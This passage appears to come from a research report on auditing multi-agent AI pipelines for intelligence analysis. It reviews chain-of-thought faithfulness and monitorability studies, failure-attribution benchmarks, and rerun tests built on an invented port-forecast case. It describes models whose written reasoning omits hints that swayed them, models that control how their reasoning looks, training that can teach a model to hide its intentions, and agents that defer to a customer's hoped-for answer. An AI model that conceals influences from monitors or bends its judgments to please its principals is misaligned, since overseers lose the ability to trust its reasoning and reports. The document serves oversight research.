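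Another of Mehta's results is hard to accept. Claude's faithfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.89 when the experiment sampled five chains of thought per problem instead of one. Sampling more chains shouldn't affect how often each one matters, so something in the measurement probably changed.

On harder tasks, a model's answer depends more on its written reasoning. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, started with chains of thought that had led to correct answers. They altered one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. With Google's small Gemma 2 model, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on school maths, 22.3 per cent on exam questions and 40.9 per cent on a set of hard reasoning puzzles.

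The kind of error doesn't explain the difference between tasks. When Jia and Mu changed only numbers, the rate at which the model passed on errors still rose from 3.9 per cent on school maths to 64.5 per cent on harder arithmetic. The rate for the puzzles may be too high, since two people rechecked one group of those cases and judged that the model had ignored the altered step in 40 per cent of them. The pattern also appeared in a small Llama model, but was much weaker in a model trained specifically for reasoning, which passed on fewer errors overall.

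Jia and Mu point out that a model's written reasoning gives monitors little information on easy tasks, because the model ignores it, and that on hard tasks the model follows mistakes in the text before anyone can step in. Their experiment gives a model a wrong step that it did not write, as can happen when one agent hands work to another. An analyst agent may therefore be most likely to build on a summariser's mistake when its question is difficult.

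Training may be one reason a model writes reasoning it doesn't use. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained tiny models on sums with a written intermediate step. When few training examples had errors in that step, the models learned to use it. Above a certain error rate, they still wrote the step but learned to calculate the answer from the original question. Commercial models are much larger, so this shows only that ordinary training can produce such behaviour.

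It would be convenient if necessary reasoning were always complete, because a reviewer could then trust the text on hard questions. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this with difficult medical diagnoses. They gave a model a patient's details, removed one detail, and compared how often it reached the correct diagnosis. If it did so at rate *p*₁ with the detail and *p*₀ without it, then the detail influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

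$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

For example, if the rates are 50 and 40 per cent, *R* is 0.2, so the reasoning should cite the detail in at least a fifth of the correct answers. If it cites the detail in only 2 per cent of them, it discloses at most a tenth of the influence.

Bürger and colleagues kept only cases where the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of reaching the diagnosis without reasoning. Among these, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of correct thyroid diagnoses, and an entry about the drug thyroxine influenced at least 24 per cent. The reasoning almost never cited either as a factor. Because the model couldn't reach the answer without reasoning, it can't have invented the reasoning to justify an answer it already had.

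In a follow-up, the researchers let the model reason without the detail and inserted it only once the model had settled on an answer. This produced 7 per cent of the full effect for sex and 14 per cent for the thyroxine entry, so the details had mostly worked by shifting the reasoning as the model wrote it. A hint could therefore bias a chain of thought throughout without appearing in it, and the reasoning would still help determine the answer. The evidence comes from models with at most 31 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

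### What developers report about recent models

Developers publish some test results for larger models in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI used tests by Guan and colleagues in which a second model, the monitor, tries to work out what the first one did, such as whether a hint affected its answer or which steps led to it.

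The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 70 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.63, while one that flags everything scores zero.

Most of Astra's decline came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of equal length, the gap between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly closed. The gap remained in a test with health questions in which the patient states an opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to support them on independent grounds. Of the published results on leading models, this one most resembles the port report, with the patient in the customer's place. In the same test, however, Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. A reviewer therefore needs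 to read both the reasoning and the final answer, because not every model follows the pattern seen in open-weight models of mentioning an influence in the reasoning but not in the answer.

Astra can also complete many more tasks without any written reasoning, and it is much better at following instructions about what its reasoning should look like, such as avoiding certain words. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed them 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

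An agency might, for innocent reasons, instruct its agents to reason under nine headings, one for each tradecraft standard. A model that controls its reasoning well would follow the format reliably, which could mislead a reviewer because the result would look like disciplined analysis however the model had reached its judgment. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability with ease of monitoring across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the instruction and the test, so a controllable model isn't automatically harder to monitor.

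Other developers' results are harder to compare. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's cards include scores for "unfaithful thinking", which appears consistently, though less in more powerful models. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as harder to monitor than that of its past models, but still legible and informative. None of the three developers publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and most of the results come from their own private evaluations, so an agency choosing a model for its analysts would have to run its own tests.

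### The dispute over explanation and monitoring

Barez and colleagues argue that nobody should treat a chain of thought as a sufficient explanation of an answer without further checks. Their main worry is that a fluent rationale persuades readers even when it is false. They had a model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning and found that 21.7 per cent relied on the written reasoning as an account of a model's internal working. Among medical papers, 14 out of 35 did so.

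The researchers who defend monitoring mostly accept this evidence, but they reply that incomplete text can still expose a great deal. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Emmons and colleagues both found in 2025 that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Using Guan's tests, OpenAI found that monitors that saw the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Monitors have also been very reliable at catching models that cheat on programming tasks.

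According to *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Korbak and colleagues, who made an early case for chain-of-thought monitoring in 2025, saw it as a lucky opportunity that might not last. OpenAI's results for Astra support the warning.

The two camps differ less on practice than their papers' titles suggest, because Barez and colleagues also want people to keep using chains of thought for monitoring. The camps disagree about how far a reader can trust a chain of thought that the model needs to do its task. Bürger and colleagues found that their models needed the reasoning and still left out influences, which weakens the simple argument that necessary reasoning can be trusted. They suggest a narrower version, which nobody has yet confirmed, that an influence will show up when the model needs many consecutive written steps to work it out. Emmons and colleagues,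 who found nearly perfect monitorability, probably tested influences of that kind.

If the narrower version is right, the port report is a hard case for monitoring. An agent can follow a tasking message that names the desired answer without working anything out, so this kind of influence could most easily go unmentioned in its reasoning. Monitoring would work better against an agent that has to plan something, such as merging two articles to fill a gap in the evidence.

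*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes the link between a model's computation and its text from the link between the text and whoever monitors it. Either link can fail independently, since a reader can miss the one sentence that matters in a faithful chain of thought, and even a careful reader can't find an influence that the text omits. A supplier should therefore give the agency evidence for both links.

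### Training models to disclose influences

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, try to train models to write more faithful reasoning, building on the test that changes the question. They add a cue to a question, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours one option, and run the model with and without it. A second model reads the reasoning and predicts what the first model answers without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state what the cue did, and training favours the new version over the old one.

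With GPT-OSS-120B, this method raised the monitor's accuracy on cues by 35 points, more than telling the model about the test or asking it to reason for longer. But accuracy on more general changes to the questions rose by only 2 points, and the improvement didn't carry over to cues against an option. An agency that used the method might get a model that discloses "the customer expects closure" but not "the customer would be surprised if the port stayed open". Every question had only two possible answers, which made an influence easy to see. A hint that moved a forecast from 70 to 85 per cent would be much less obvious.

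Disclosure doesn't improve the judgment, either. Hase and Potts state that a trained model may defer to the professor as much as before. An analyst agent that wrote "the customer hopes for this answer, so I have leaned towards it" would be faithful, but its report would still fail the requirement of objectivity.

One alternative is to train the model to give the same answer whatever the user prefers. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the tendency to agree with the user as a failure of consistency, because the answer changes when only the user's stated preference differs. Developers can penalise that change directly. Consistency seems a better goal for intelligence analysis, where the customer's preference should have no effect on the answer. But training for it isn't a safe remedy yet, since Pres and colleagues cite an experiment in which it made the tendency to agree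 stronger.

Training can also make reasoning less informative. Davies and Bearman warn that if developers penalise particular content in the chain of thought, a model may learn to hide its intentions while continuing the behaviour. For example, if a supplier trained its agents never to write about pleasing the customer, the logs would look better but reviewers would lose a useful warning.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* identifies rewards that don't match what the developer wants as another cause. It also lists several causes that other researchers have raised, including grading that accidentally takes the reasoning into account. An agency could face all of these without knowing it, because they happen before the model reaches the pipeline.

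### Full reasoning, a summary or nothing

A log can store only the reasoning that the supplier hands over. An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can record every word. According to Davies and Bearman, developers of the leading closed models have reason to withhold the raw text, because competitors could use it to train their own models and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Some suppliers therefore provide only a summary, or nothing. What they provide can differ between products and change over time, so an agency should settle in the contract what it will receive.

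A summary of an agent's reasoning is weaker evidence than the original, because the program that wrote it could have dropped an important sentence, such as one about the customer's hopes. The log should state whether it contains the summary or the original, since a reviewer who sees a summary labeled "chain of thought" might think she is reading what the analyst agent wrote. The log should also show when the supplier provides neither, because an empty field could otherwise mean that the agent didn't reason, which does happen with recent models.

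Outside evaluators sometimes see the raw reasoning. Developers shared internal models and the models' full reasoning with METR for a trial risk assessment, under agreed terms. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research tested Astra for three days and could read its reasoning for two of them. Apollo could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra with an older model.

Davies and Bearman want developers to offer this access to qualified third parties, including governments. An intelligence agency might be able to negotiate it for a pipeline that writes assessments. If not, the supplier could keep the raw text and deposit a hash of it with the agency, so a cleared inspector could check the original in a dispute.

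Even the full text may be hard to follow. When OpenAI published reasoning from agents that had misbehaved, it added "plain-language interpretations" next to the original. Davies and Bearman propose that developers score the legibility of reasoning from 0, for unintelligible text, to 4, for text that is easy to follow. Reviewers of political analysis are unlikely to be specialists in language models, so they would need text that scores near the top of that scale.

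### From test questions to analytic judgments

None of these experiments tested a geopolitical forecast, so applying their results to the port judgment is an inference. Most used questions with a known answer, where an influence is visible when the model switches from one option to another. The tests by Guan and colleagues are somewhat closer to forecasting. According to *The First Few Tokens Matter*, they include giving advice that stored notes about the user can affect, and making moral judgments alongside a misleading suggestion. The diagnoses in Bürger's study also resemble analysis, because the model has to combine many weak signs. Hidden influences appeared in that study too, which is some reason to expect them in forecasts.

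A customer's preference is fairly similar to a hint planted in an exam question. Both put the desired answer in the prompt without giving the model any evidence that it is true. The important difference is that the exam hint is irrelevant by design, while a customer's message may combine a preference with real information, such as a diplomat's report of what a minister said. An agent would be right to use that information, and a reviewer can't always separate it from the preference.

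The argument from necessity probably applies less strongly to forecasts than to mathematics. A model can read nine summaries and write "closure is very likely" without any intermediate steps, and that judgment does not depend on a calculation the way 30 depends on 13. Written reasoning is more likely to matter where the analysis involves working, such as a timeline of ship movements or an estimate built from several numbers. An agency could therefore require agents to calculate their likelihoods from recorded estimates, as in the earlier sum with likelihood ratios. The final number would then depend on the written steps, although a hint could still affect the estimates.

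All this makes mention and silence very different kinds of evidence. If an agent's reasoning mentions that the customer hopes for closure and then leans that way, the reviewer has a good lead. If the reasoning never mentions it, she has learned much less than she might think. Suppose she starts with a 50 per cent chance that the hint affected the judgment, and that the reasoning mentions such an influence at rate *m* when it is real and never mentions it otherwise. After finding no mention, the chance is

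$$\frac{0.5\,(1-m)}{0.5\,(1-m)+0.5}$$

The chance is 32 per cent if the reasoning mentions the influence 53.9 per cent of the time, the rate Young measured for expert hints. It rises to 43 per cent at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of 25 per cent. If the rate is only 2 per cent, closer to what Bürger and colleagues found for the patient's sex, the chance is still 49 per cent, and the reviewer has learned almost nothing from reading the reasoning.

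Messages between agents are better evidence than private reasoning of what information an agent could have used. An analyst agent can ignore its own chain of thought, but anything it takes from a document it hasn't seen must come from the summary it was sent. A reviewer can therefore treat the wording of a hand-off as a limit on what the next agent could have used from that document. Any reasons the message gives for its conclusions are still only the sender's account.

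## Finding which step caused a wrong judgment

In the invented case, suppose the six months pass, the port stays open, and the customer asks why the report said "very likely". The hoped-for answer in the tasking message caused that wording only if the pipeline would have written something else without it, and the log has no record of a run without it. A reviewer who finds the hoped-for answer may well stop looking anyway.

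Blaming an agent or step for a wrong judgment also means claiming that the judgment causally depended on it. Reading the log can suggest which agent or step was at fault, but only a rerun can test that.

### What it means to blame a step

Most researchers who study failures in multi-agent systems use the definition of a decisive error from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark. An error is decisive if correcting it would have made the failed run succeed, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones free to adjust. If several errors qualify, the earliest is treated as the decisive one. The agent that made the decisive error is considered responsible for the failure.

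*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. At step 12, one agent retrieved a ranking. At step 16, another agent compared the lists but left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth, and counted the film just below it instead. At step 19, the system answered five, when the correct answer was six. The decisive error was at step 16, because a correct comparison there would have led to six.

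Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule. When one agent invents a fact and a later agent whose job is to catch such errors misses it, they blame the later agent, because until then the run could still have recovered. In the port report, the blame under the Who&When rule would probably fall on the first agent that treated three copies of one story as three confirmations, while under Chen's rule it would fall on the critic. The log isn't enough to choose between the rules, because the choice depends on what each agent should have done.

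Experts also disagree when they apply the same rule. When Chen's annotators first labelled failures independently, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Labels are more useful when they specify which point in the run they refer to. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) separates an error's origin from the moment it takes effect, the first visible deviation, the later symptoms and the final failure.

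### How errors pass between agents

A summariser can drop a qualifier. If an article reports that closure is possible "should the talks fail" and the summary mentions only that closure is possible, the analyst agents will write about the risk without its condition. The chance of losing a caveat grows with each rewrite. If each rewrite keeps a given caveat 90 per cent of the time, the caveat survives three rewrites 73 per cent of the time.

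An agent can also restate a guess as a fact. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) treats each hand-off as an implicit contract that the receiving agent should preserve the meaning of what it received, avoid treating uncertain information as established, and respect the task's requirements. In the paper's example, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the final answer repeated the mistake. The program's output was right and a graph of the hand-offs would have looked normal, so a reviewer could find the error only by comparing that output with what the next agent wrote.

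Most misuse of a source may not matter much to the outcome. In runs where researchers had planted one error, a step that Guo's method flagged for misusing its source was the decisive error 59.5 per cent of the time. In natural failures, a flagged step was the decisive error only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 5.2 per cent for an unflagged step. A garbled summary is therefore worth testing, but a reviewer shouldn't assume that it explains the judgment.

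A critic agent is supposed to stop these errors, but it may approve the draft after a shallow check. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) describes agents that wrote an unusable chess program. The reviewing agents had checked, for example, whether the code compiled, but not whether the program followed the rules of chess. Critics and analysts can also give way to each other. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites earlier work in which debate between agents suppressed correct minority views. In the port pipeline, an analyst could drop its objection because the other analyst and the critic sounded sure.

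Cemri's MAST study is the best-known survey of how multi-agent systems fail. Six experts spent over 20 hours each reading 150 logs from programming and maths tasks and identified 14 types of failure. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled 1,642 logs from seven systems. Flaws in the system's design, such as repeated steps and ignored instructions, made up about 44 per cent of the failures, breakdowns between agents 32 per cent, and missing or faulty checks 24 per cent.

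Withheld information accounted for less than 1 per cent, but it would be risky to conclude from this that dropped caveats are rare in analysis. Cemri and colleagues point out that missing information looks much the same whether one agent withheld it, another ignored it, or the software lost it. A report also still reads well when a caveat is missing, whereas a program with missing information often crashes.

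Three annotators applied MAST's labels consistently, reaching an agreement of 0.88 after refining the definitions together, and the model's agreement with people was 0.77. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that agreement shows the labels are reproducible, not that they identify causes. Cemri and colleagues came closer to identifying causes by changing a system and running it again. Adding a check of the program against the task's overall goal raised one system's success rate by 15.6 per cent.

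### Finding the step by reading the log

Who&When contains 184 logs of failed runs on questions with known answers, many of which required web searches. People marked the agent to blame and the decisive step, and models are tested on naming both from the log. The shorter logs average 9 steps and the longer ones 29, so a random guess at the step would be right about 11 per cent of the time on the shorter logs and 3 per cent on the longer ones. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that in the first results, from 2025, models named the right step in 25.5 per cent of the shorter logs and 8.8 per cent of the longer ones.

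Identifying the agent that caused a wrong judgment is much easier than identifying the step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that, on the longer logs, GPT-4o identified the right agent in 60 per cent of cases and the right step in 7 per cent. A model can pick the right agent for the wrong reason, since there are only five or six agents to choose from and some act many times.

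Two other collections define the task differently. TRAIL (2025) provides logs in which people marked the errors, and a classification of error types. In Aegis (unrelated to Nian and colleagues' security program of the same name), a model has to name every faulty agent in a conversation.

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model specifically to find failures. To get training data, the researchers replayed failed runs with changes and used a program to insert errors into runs. Many of the labels therefore come from experiments rather than from a person reading the run. The model has only 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 2,500 failed runs, but it outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18 per cent.

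Results improved considerably in 2026. Deng and colleagues have a model draw a graph of which steps used which earlier content, look for suspicious steps, and trace their effects forward. The model then considers whether a correct alternative at each suspicious step would have prevented the failure, without running that alternative. Guo and colleagues have a model audit selected hand-offs before it gives a verdict. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked recent commercial models directly which step caused the failure. Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failures whose logs include everything each agent received, and let an agent search the logs.

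| Method | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given the whole log | Who&When, longer | 60% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | Who&When, longer | 82% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | Who&When, shorter | 67% | 51% |
| Hand-off audit | Who&When, longer | 59% | 31% |
| Hand-off audit | Who&When, shorter | 67% | 54% |
| Dependency graph | Who&When, all | 72% | 53% |
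| Agent searching the full log | TraceElephant | 66% | 30% |
| Agent searching the full log, with reruns | TraceElephant | 67% | 33% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Zheng's results for the longer logs appear to come from only 28 of them, so each log accounts for 3.6 percentage points. Even the best methods miss the decisive step in about half of cases overall, and in nearly two-thirds of the longer logs. A "step" in these logs is usually one agent's turn, and every log has far fewer events than the port pipeline's 3,400.

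A more complete log makes diagnosis easier. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, accuracy in identifying the step that caused the error fell from 30 to 17 per cent. They also estimate that in at least 21 per cent of Who&When's cases, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from the agents' outputs alone, which are all an agency has if it stores only the messages its agents send.

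Zheng and colleagues found signs that models could get better at identifying the step that caused an error. When asked directly, a 7-billion-parameter model identified that step in 13 per cent of the shorter logs, while a simple classifier using the model's internal activations identified it in 48 per cent. However, the classifier was trained on labelled examples, so part of its success may come from learning where errors usually occur in a log.

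### Planted errors are easier to find

Deng's method scores far higher on *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 12,326 failures. It identified the right step in 80 per cent of 300 text logs. The researchers built the benchmark by replaying a successful run exactly up to some step and then planting an error. They kept the result only if the run then failed, as *ReCast* (2026) explains. This is much better evidence of cause than an annotator's opinion, because the same run succeeded without the error.

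The drawback of planting errors is that they may look artificial. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a basic word-counting classifier that read each step's reasoning separately, so it couldn't compare steps. In the two systems that record reasoning, it found between 95 and 100 per cent of the errors. In one of these systems, the reasoning stopped right after the planted error in 310 of 311 logs. Models trained on those logs scored nearly 100 per cent, but lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao replaced the missing reasoning with plausible text, while models without that training lost at most 9.

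Another collection mixes both kinds of failure. A classifier that saw only the words of the current turn found 66 per cent of the planted errors but 20 per cent of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48 and 55 per cent. Their overall scores were identical, because of the proportions in which the collection's makers had mixed the two kinds. (The two kinds also came largely from different tasks, which may explain part of the gap.)

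The choice of scoring measure can also mislead. On Aegis, a rule that blames every agent scored 49 per cent on a measure that gives partial credit, while GPT-4.1 scored 50. When Xu and Gao counted only exactly correct answers, the rule scored 1.5 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7. An agency that sees a high figure for automatic diagnosis should therefore ask whether the errors were planted and what counted as correct.

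### How far these tasks resemble analysis

Nearly all of this research starts from a run that definitely failed, such as one that counted five films when the correct count was six. No outcome can prove a single "very likely" judgment wrong in that way, so "the step whose correction would have turned failure into success" has no clear meaning for the port report.

Knowing the right answer also helps in finding the faulty step. In Chen's experiments, accuracy at identifying the step fell from 30 to 26 per cent when the searching agent didn't have the correct answer, and a reviewer of a new forecast never has it. But the agents in Who&When's tasks work much like those in the port pipeline. They search, read, pass on notes and combine them, so the ways errors spread probably carry over to analysis much better than the accuracy figures do.

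In the experiment closest to intelligence and policy analysis, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had groups of agents forecast 100 real events from the prediction market Polymarket, including political and geopolitical ones. The groups used the same model and tools in five arrangements. Brier scores ranged from 0.153 for a sequential pipeline to 0.181 for agents that had to reach a consensus. The market's own prices scored 0.152. No difference between arrangements was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that distinguishing the consensus arrangement from the others would take about 500 questions, and that distinguishing most other pairs would take up to about 2,500.

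If 100 outcomes are too few to establish the effect of rearranging all the agents, an agency is very unlikely to detect the effect of one sentence by waiting for outcomes. It can instead compare the judgments themselves to find which step changed the stated likelihood, and it can do this on the day the report is finished.

### How a rerun test works

Before a rerun, the investigator first keeps the documents, the agents' instructions, the settings and the model version the same as in the log. The agents should read stored copies of the documents, without live search. She also has to choose where the rerun starts. If the collector runs again, it may write new queries for which the log has no results, but a rerun that starts after collection can't detect any effect on which documents the collector looked for.

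The reviewer then changes one element and leaves the rest alone. She can test a sentence's effect by deleting it, but that also shortens the message, so replacing it with a neutral sentence of similar length is a better comparison. Another version, in which the customer hopes for the opposite answer, would show whether the pipeline follows the customer's preference in both directions.

Next, she runs each version many times, because a few runs are weak evidence. Suppose she runs each five times and gets "very likely" four times with the sentence and twice without it. The difference is 40 percentage points, but the uncertainty is about 55 points either way, so the sentence may have no effect.

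Finally, she compares the two sets of results on a measure she chose in advance, such as the share of runs that say "very likely" or stronger. If that share is *p*₁ in *n*₁ runs of the original and *p*₀ in *n*₀ runs of the changed version, an approximate 95 per cent interval for the difference is

$$(p_1 - p_0) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0}}$$

The cost is moderate. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's sequential pipeline used about 55,000 tokens per question, which cost 36 cents. At the same price per token, one run of the port pipeline would cost about $12, and 60 runs about $740.

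### What makes reruns hard

Small effects take many runs to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift from 50 to 60 per cent, the investigator would need nearly 390 runs of each version, at a total cost of almost $10,000. She could make the runs more alike by setting the temperature to zero, but then she would be testing the pipeline at a setting it didn't originally use.

The supplier may have retired the model version that wrote the report, and a rerun with its successor shows only how the successor behaves. A newer model may also have learned during training whether the port closed, which would spoil any test of a forecast. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov avoided this by using only events settled at least 30 days after their model's training data ended. An agency can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but with a closed one, it is safer to run the test when the report is finished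 than to wait for a dispute.

Web sources pose a similar problem, because a live search after the event would return news of the outcome. The investigator therefore needs the page text as the agents received it.

Testing many elements creates false alarms. At the usual 95 per cent level, testing 20 harmless elements will wrongly flag one on average. Reading the log first helps to shorten the list of elements to test. In the experiments in *VERSE* (2026), researchers planted faults in successful runs, and a model that read the logs identified the type of failure far more reliably than where it occurred. The model's stated confidence was also informative. When it exceeded 0.85, as it did in 45 per cent of cases, the model was right 95 per cent of the time. Naturally occurring faults are probably harder to diagnose.

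Causes can also combine, in which case a test that changes one element at a time may miss them. In VERSE, planting two faults at once made 81 per cent of successful runs fail, more than either fault did alone. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the broader point that interactions can cause accidents even when every component works as designed. In the port pipeline, the customer's hope might matter only when the evidence already looks strong, as it does when three documents seem to agree. To find out, the investigator would need to compare four versions: one with both faults, one with each fault alone, and one with neither.

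Backup causes are just as hard to handle. If both analyst agents read the hint and either one's draft is enough to persuade the editor, removing the hint from one analyst's prompt changes nothing, which could wrongly suggest that the hint had no effect. Testing every combination would solve this, but six elements give 64 combinations, and running each one 30 times would cost nearly $24,000. She therefore has to choose the combinations she finds plausible and state which ones she left out.

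### Testing the sentence in the tasking message

In the invented case, the investigator skips the collection step and reruns the rest of the pipeline on the 60 stored documents. She runs it 30 times with the original tasking message and 30 times with a version that replaces the hoped-for answer with a neutral sentence.

| Tasking message | "Very likely" or stronger | Weaker | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
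| With the hoped-for answer | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| Without it | 13 | 17 | 43% |

The difference is 37 points, with an approximate 95 per cent interval of 14 to 59. If the sentence made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 such tests. The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. An effect of 14 points would be modest, while one of 59 would mean that the customer's wish largely determined the wording.

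The first row is also a check on the test. The original message usually leads to the published wording, so the report was typical of its pipeline. If only 3 of the 30 runs had said "very likely", she would have to suspect that the model had changed or that the published run was unusual.

No agent mentioned the sentence in its reasoning in any of the 30 runs that included it, much as in the planted-hint experiments. The test compared the pipeline's output with and without the sentence, so it didn't depend on agents reporting the sentence's influence.

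The log made the test possible because it held everything the investigator had to keep fixed. But the result came from 60 new runs, and she couldn't have found it by reading the 3,400 original events more carefully. She should store the new runs with the log so others can check her work.

The test shows that the customer's preference influences this pipeline's judgments on this question, so the process doesn't meet the tradecraft requirement of independence from political considerations. It doesn't show that the sentence caused the wording in the report the customer received, because 13 of the 30 runs without the sentence produced the same wording.

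She can put limits on that probability. About 80 in 100 runs with the sentence would produce "very likely", compared with 43 in 100 without it. So at least 37 of the 80 (46 per cent) would have that wording because of the sentence. At most 57 (71 per cent) would, because only 57 runs in 100 would produce weaker wording without it. Before allowing for sampling error, the chance that the sentence made the difference in the delivered report is therefore between 46 and 71 per cent. More reruns would make these limits more precise but wouldn't close the gap between them, because nobody can repeat the original run without the sentence and with the same random choices.

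## Checking the record: what reviewers read and what they catch

A rerun with 60 new runs makes sense after a dispute, but most reports never get one. At best, a reviewer has a few hours to check a report before it goes to the customer.

Reading the invented port report's log of 1.4 million words would take 95 hours at 250 words a minute. Checking the report's 24 factual claims against their sources would take 2.4 hours at six minutes each. So in practice, a reviewer checks the claims and opens the log only when she needs to trace one of them. Kim and colleagues point out that reconstructing an agent's work more carefully gives a better audit, but takes more resources as the session gets longer.

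### Choosing what to check

If she doesn't have 2.4 hours, she can check a random sample. Suppose 2 of the 24 claims lack support. If she checks *n* of them, the chance that she finds at least one bad claim is

$$P = 1-\frac{(24-n)(23-n)}{24\times 23}$$

If the reviewer checks 6 of the 24 claims, she has a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two bad ones. Checking 12 raises that to 76 per cent, and she would have to check 19 to reach 95 per cent. Even with 12 checks, she has only a 24 per cent chance of finding both. Finding nothing wrong with 6 claims is therefore weak evidence that the other 18 are clean.

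She could instead start with the claims most likely to be wrong or to matter, such as those that the main judgment depends on, those that passed through several summaries, and those with no linked passage. Suppose there are 8 of these. If both bad claims are on this list, checking 6 from it finds at least one 96 per cent of the time. If neither is, she finds nothing. She could also split the six checks, taking 4 from the list and 2 at random from the other 16 claims. Only the random checks can show her that the list missed a bad claim. Her chance of finding at least one is then 79 per cent if both are on the list and 24 per cent if neither is.

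Good signals of which answers to doubt can save reviewers a lot of work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work but 29.6 per cent of the other's, probably because the second system's signals were better.

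Neither kind of sample would catch the two faults in the port report, because neither fault is an unsupported claim. But reading the tasking message takes a minute, and tracing the evidence for one judgment to its source might take an hour, so reviewers should do both before sampling.

Reviewers already seem to check only a sample of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes interviews in which 17 software developers said they spot-checked their agents' work and relied on rules of thumb instead of reviewing everything. It also cites a small study of four engineers whose attention declined as a task went on. If intelligence reviewers behave the same way, they are more likely to miss faults that appear late in a log.

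### How consistently people apply the standards

ODNI's evaluators grade a report on each tradecraft standard, mostly on a scale from "poor" to "excellent". In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested whether different people using the scale reach the same result. They recruited 15 people who had or were working towards research degrees in the humanities and had experience marking essays. After two hours of training, the raters spent four days grading 64 reports on four made-up intelligence problems. They skipped the standard on changes from earlier judgments because there were no earlier reports.

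The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and close to 0 when a score says almost nothing about the report. Averaging the scores of several raters improved it considerably:

| Number of raters averaged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

Reliability below 0.40 is conventionally considered poor. A single reviewer's grade for the port report would therefore depend heavily on which reviewer the agency picked. Three raters together are tolerably reliable, and more so (0.76) without the standard on charts and maps, which they applied very inconsistently. ODNI's procedure also uses three people, with two agreeing on a rating and a third checking it, but nobody outside the agencies knows how consistent its results are.

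One rater complained that the scale "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". Another had to give a high score to a report that didn't answer the question. A report that stated a probability with no explanation could get "fair", while one that tried to explain its probability and got it wrong lost marks. A pipeline that adds headings and labels to every draft could therefore score well even if its analysis is poor.

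Professional evaluators might agree more often than these raters did, though real reports are also harder to grade than short, self-contained exercises. Raters can also agree and still be wrong, for example if all 15 reward the same headings. Using the scale properly is slow, because to judge whether a report covers the plausible alternatives, a rater has to work out what they are, which is much of the analyst's job. Looking for specific faults is quicker, and two reviewers can more easily settle whether a fault is there.

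### Does a documented method improve judgment?

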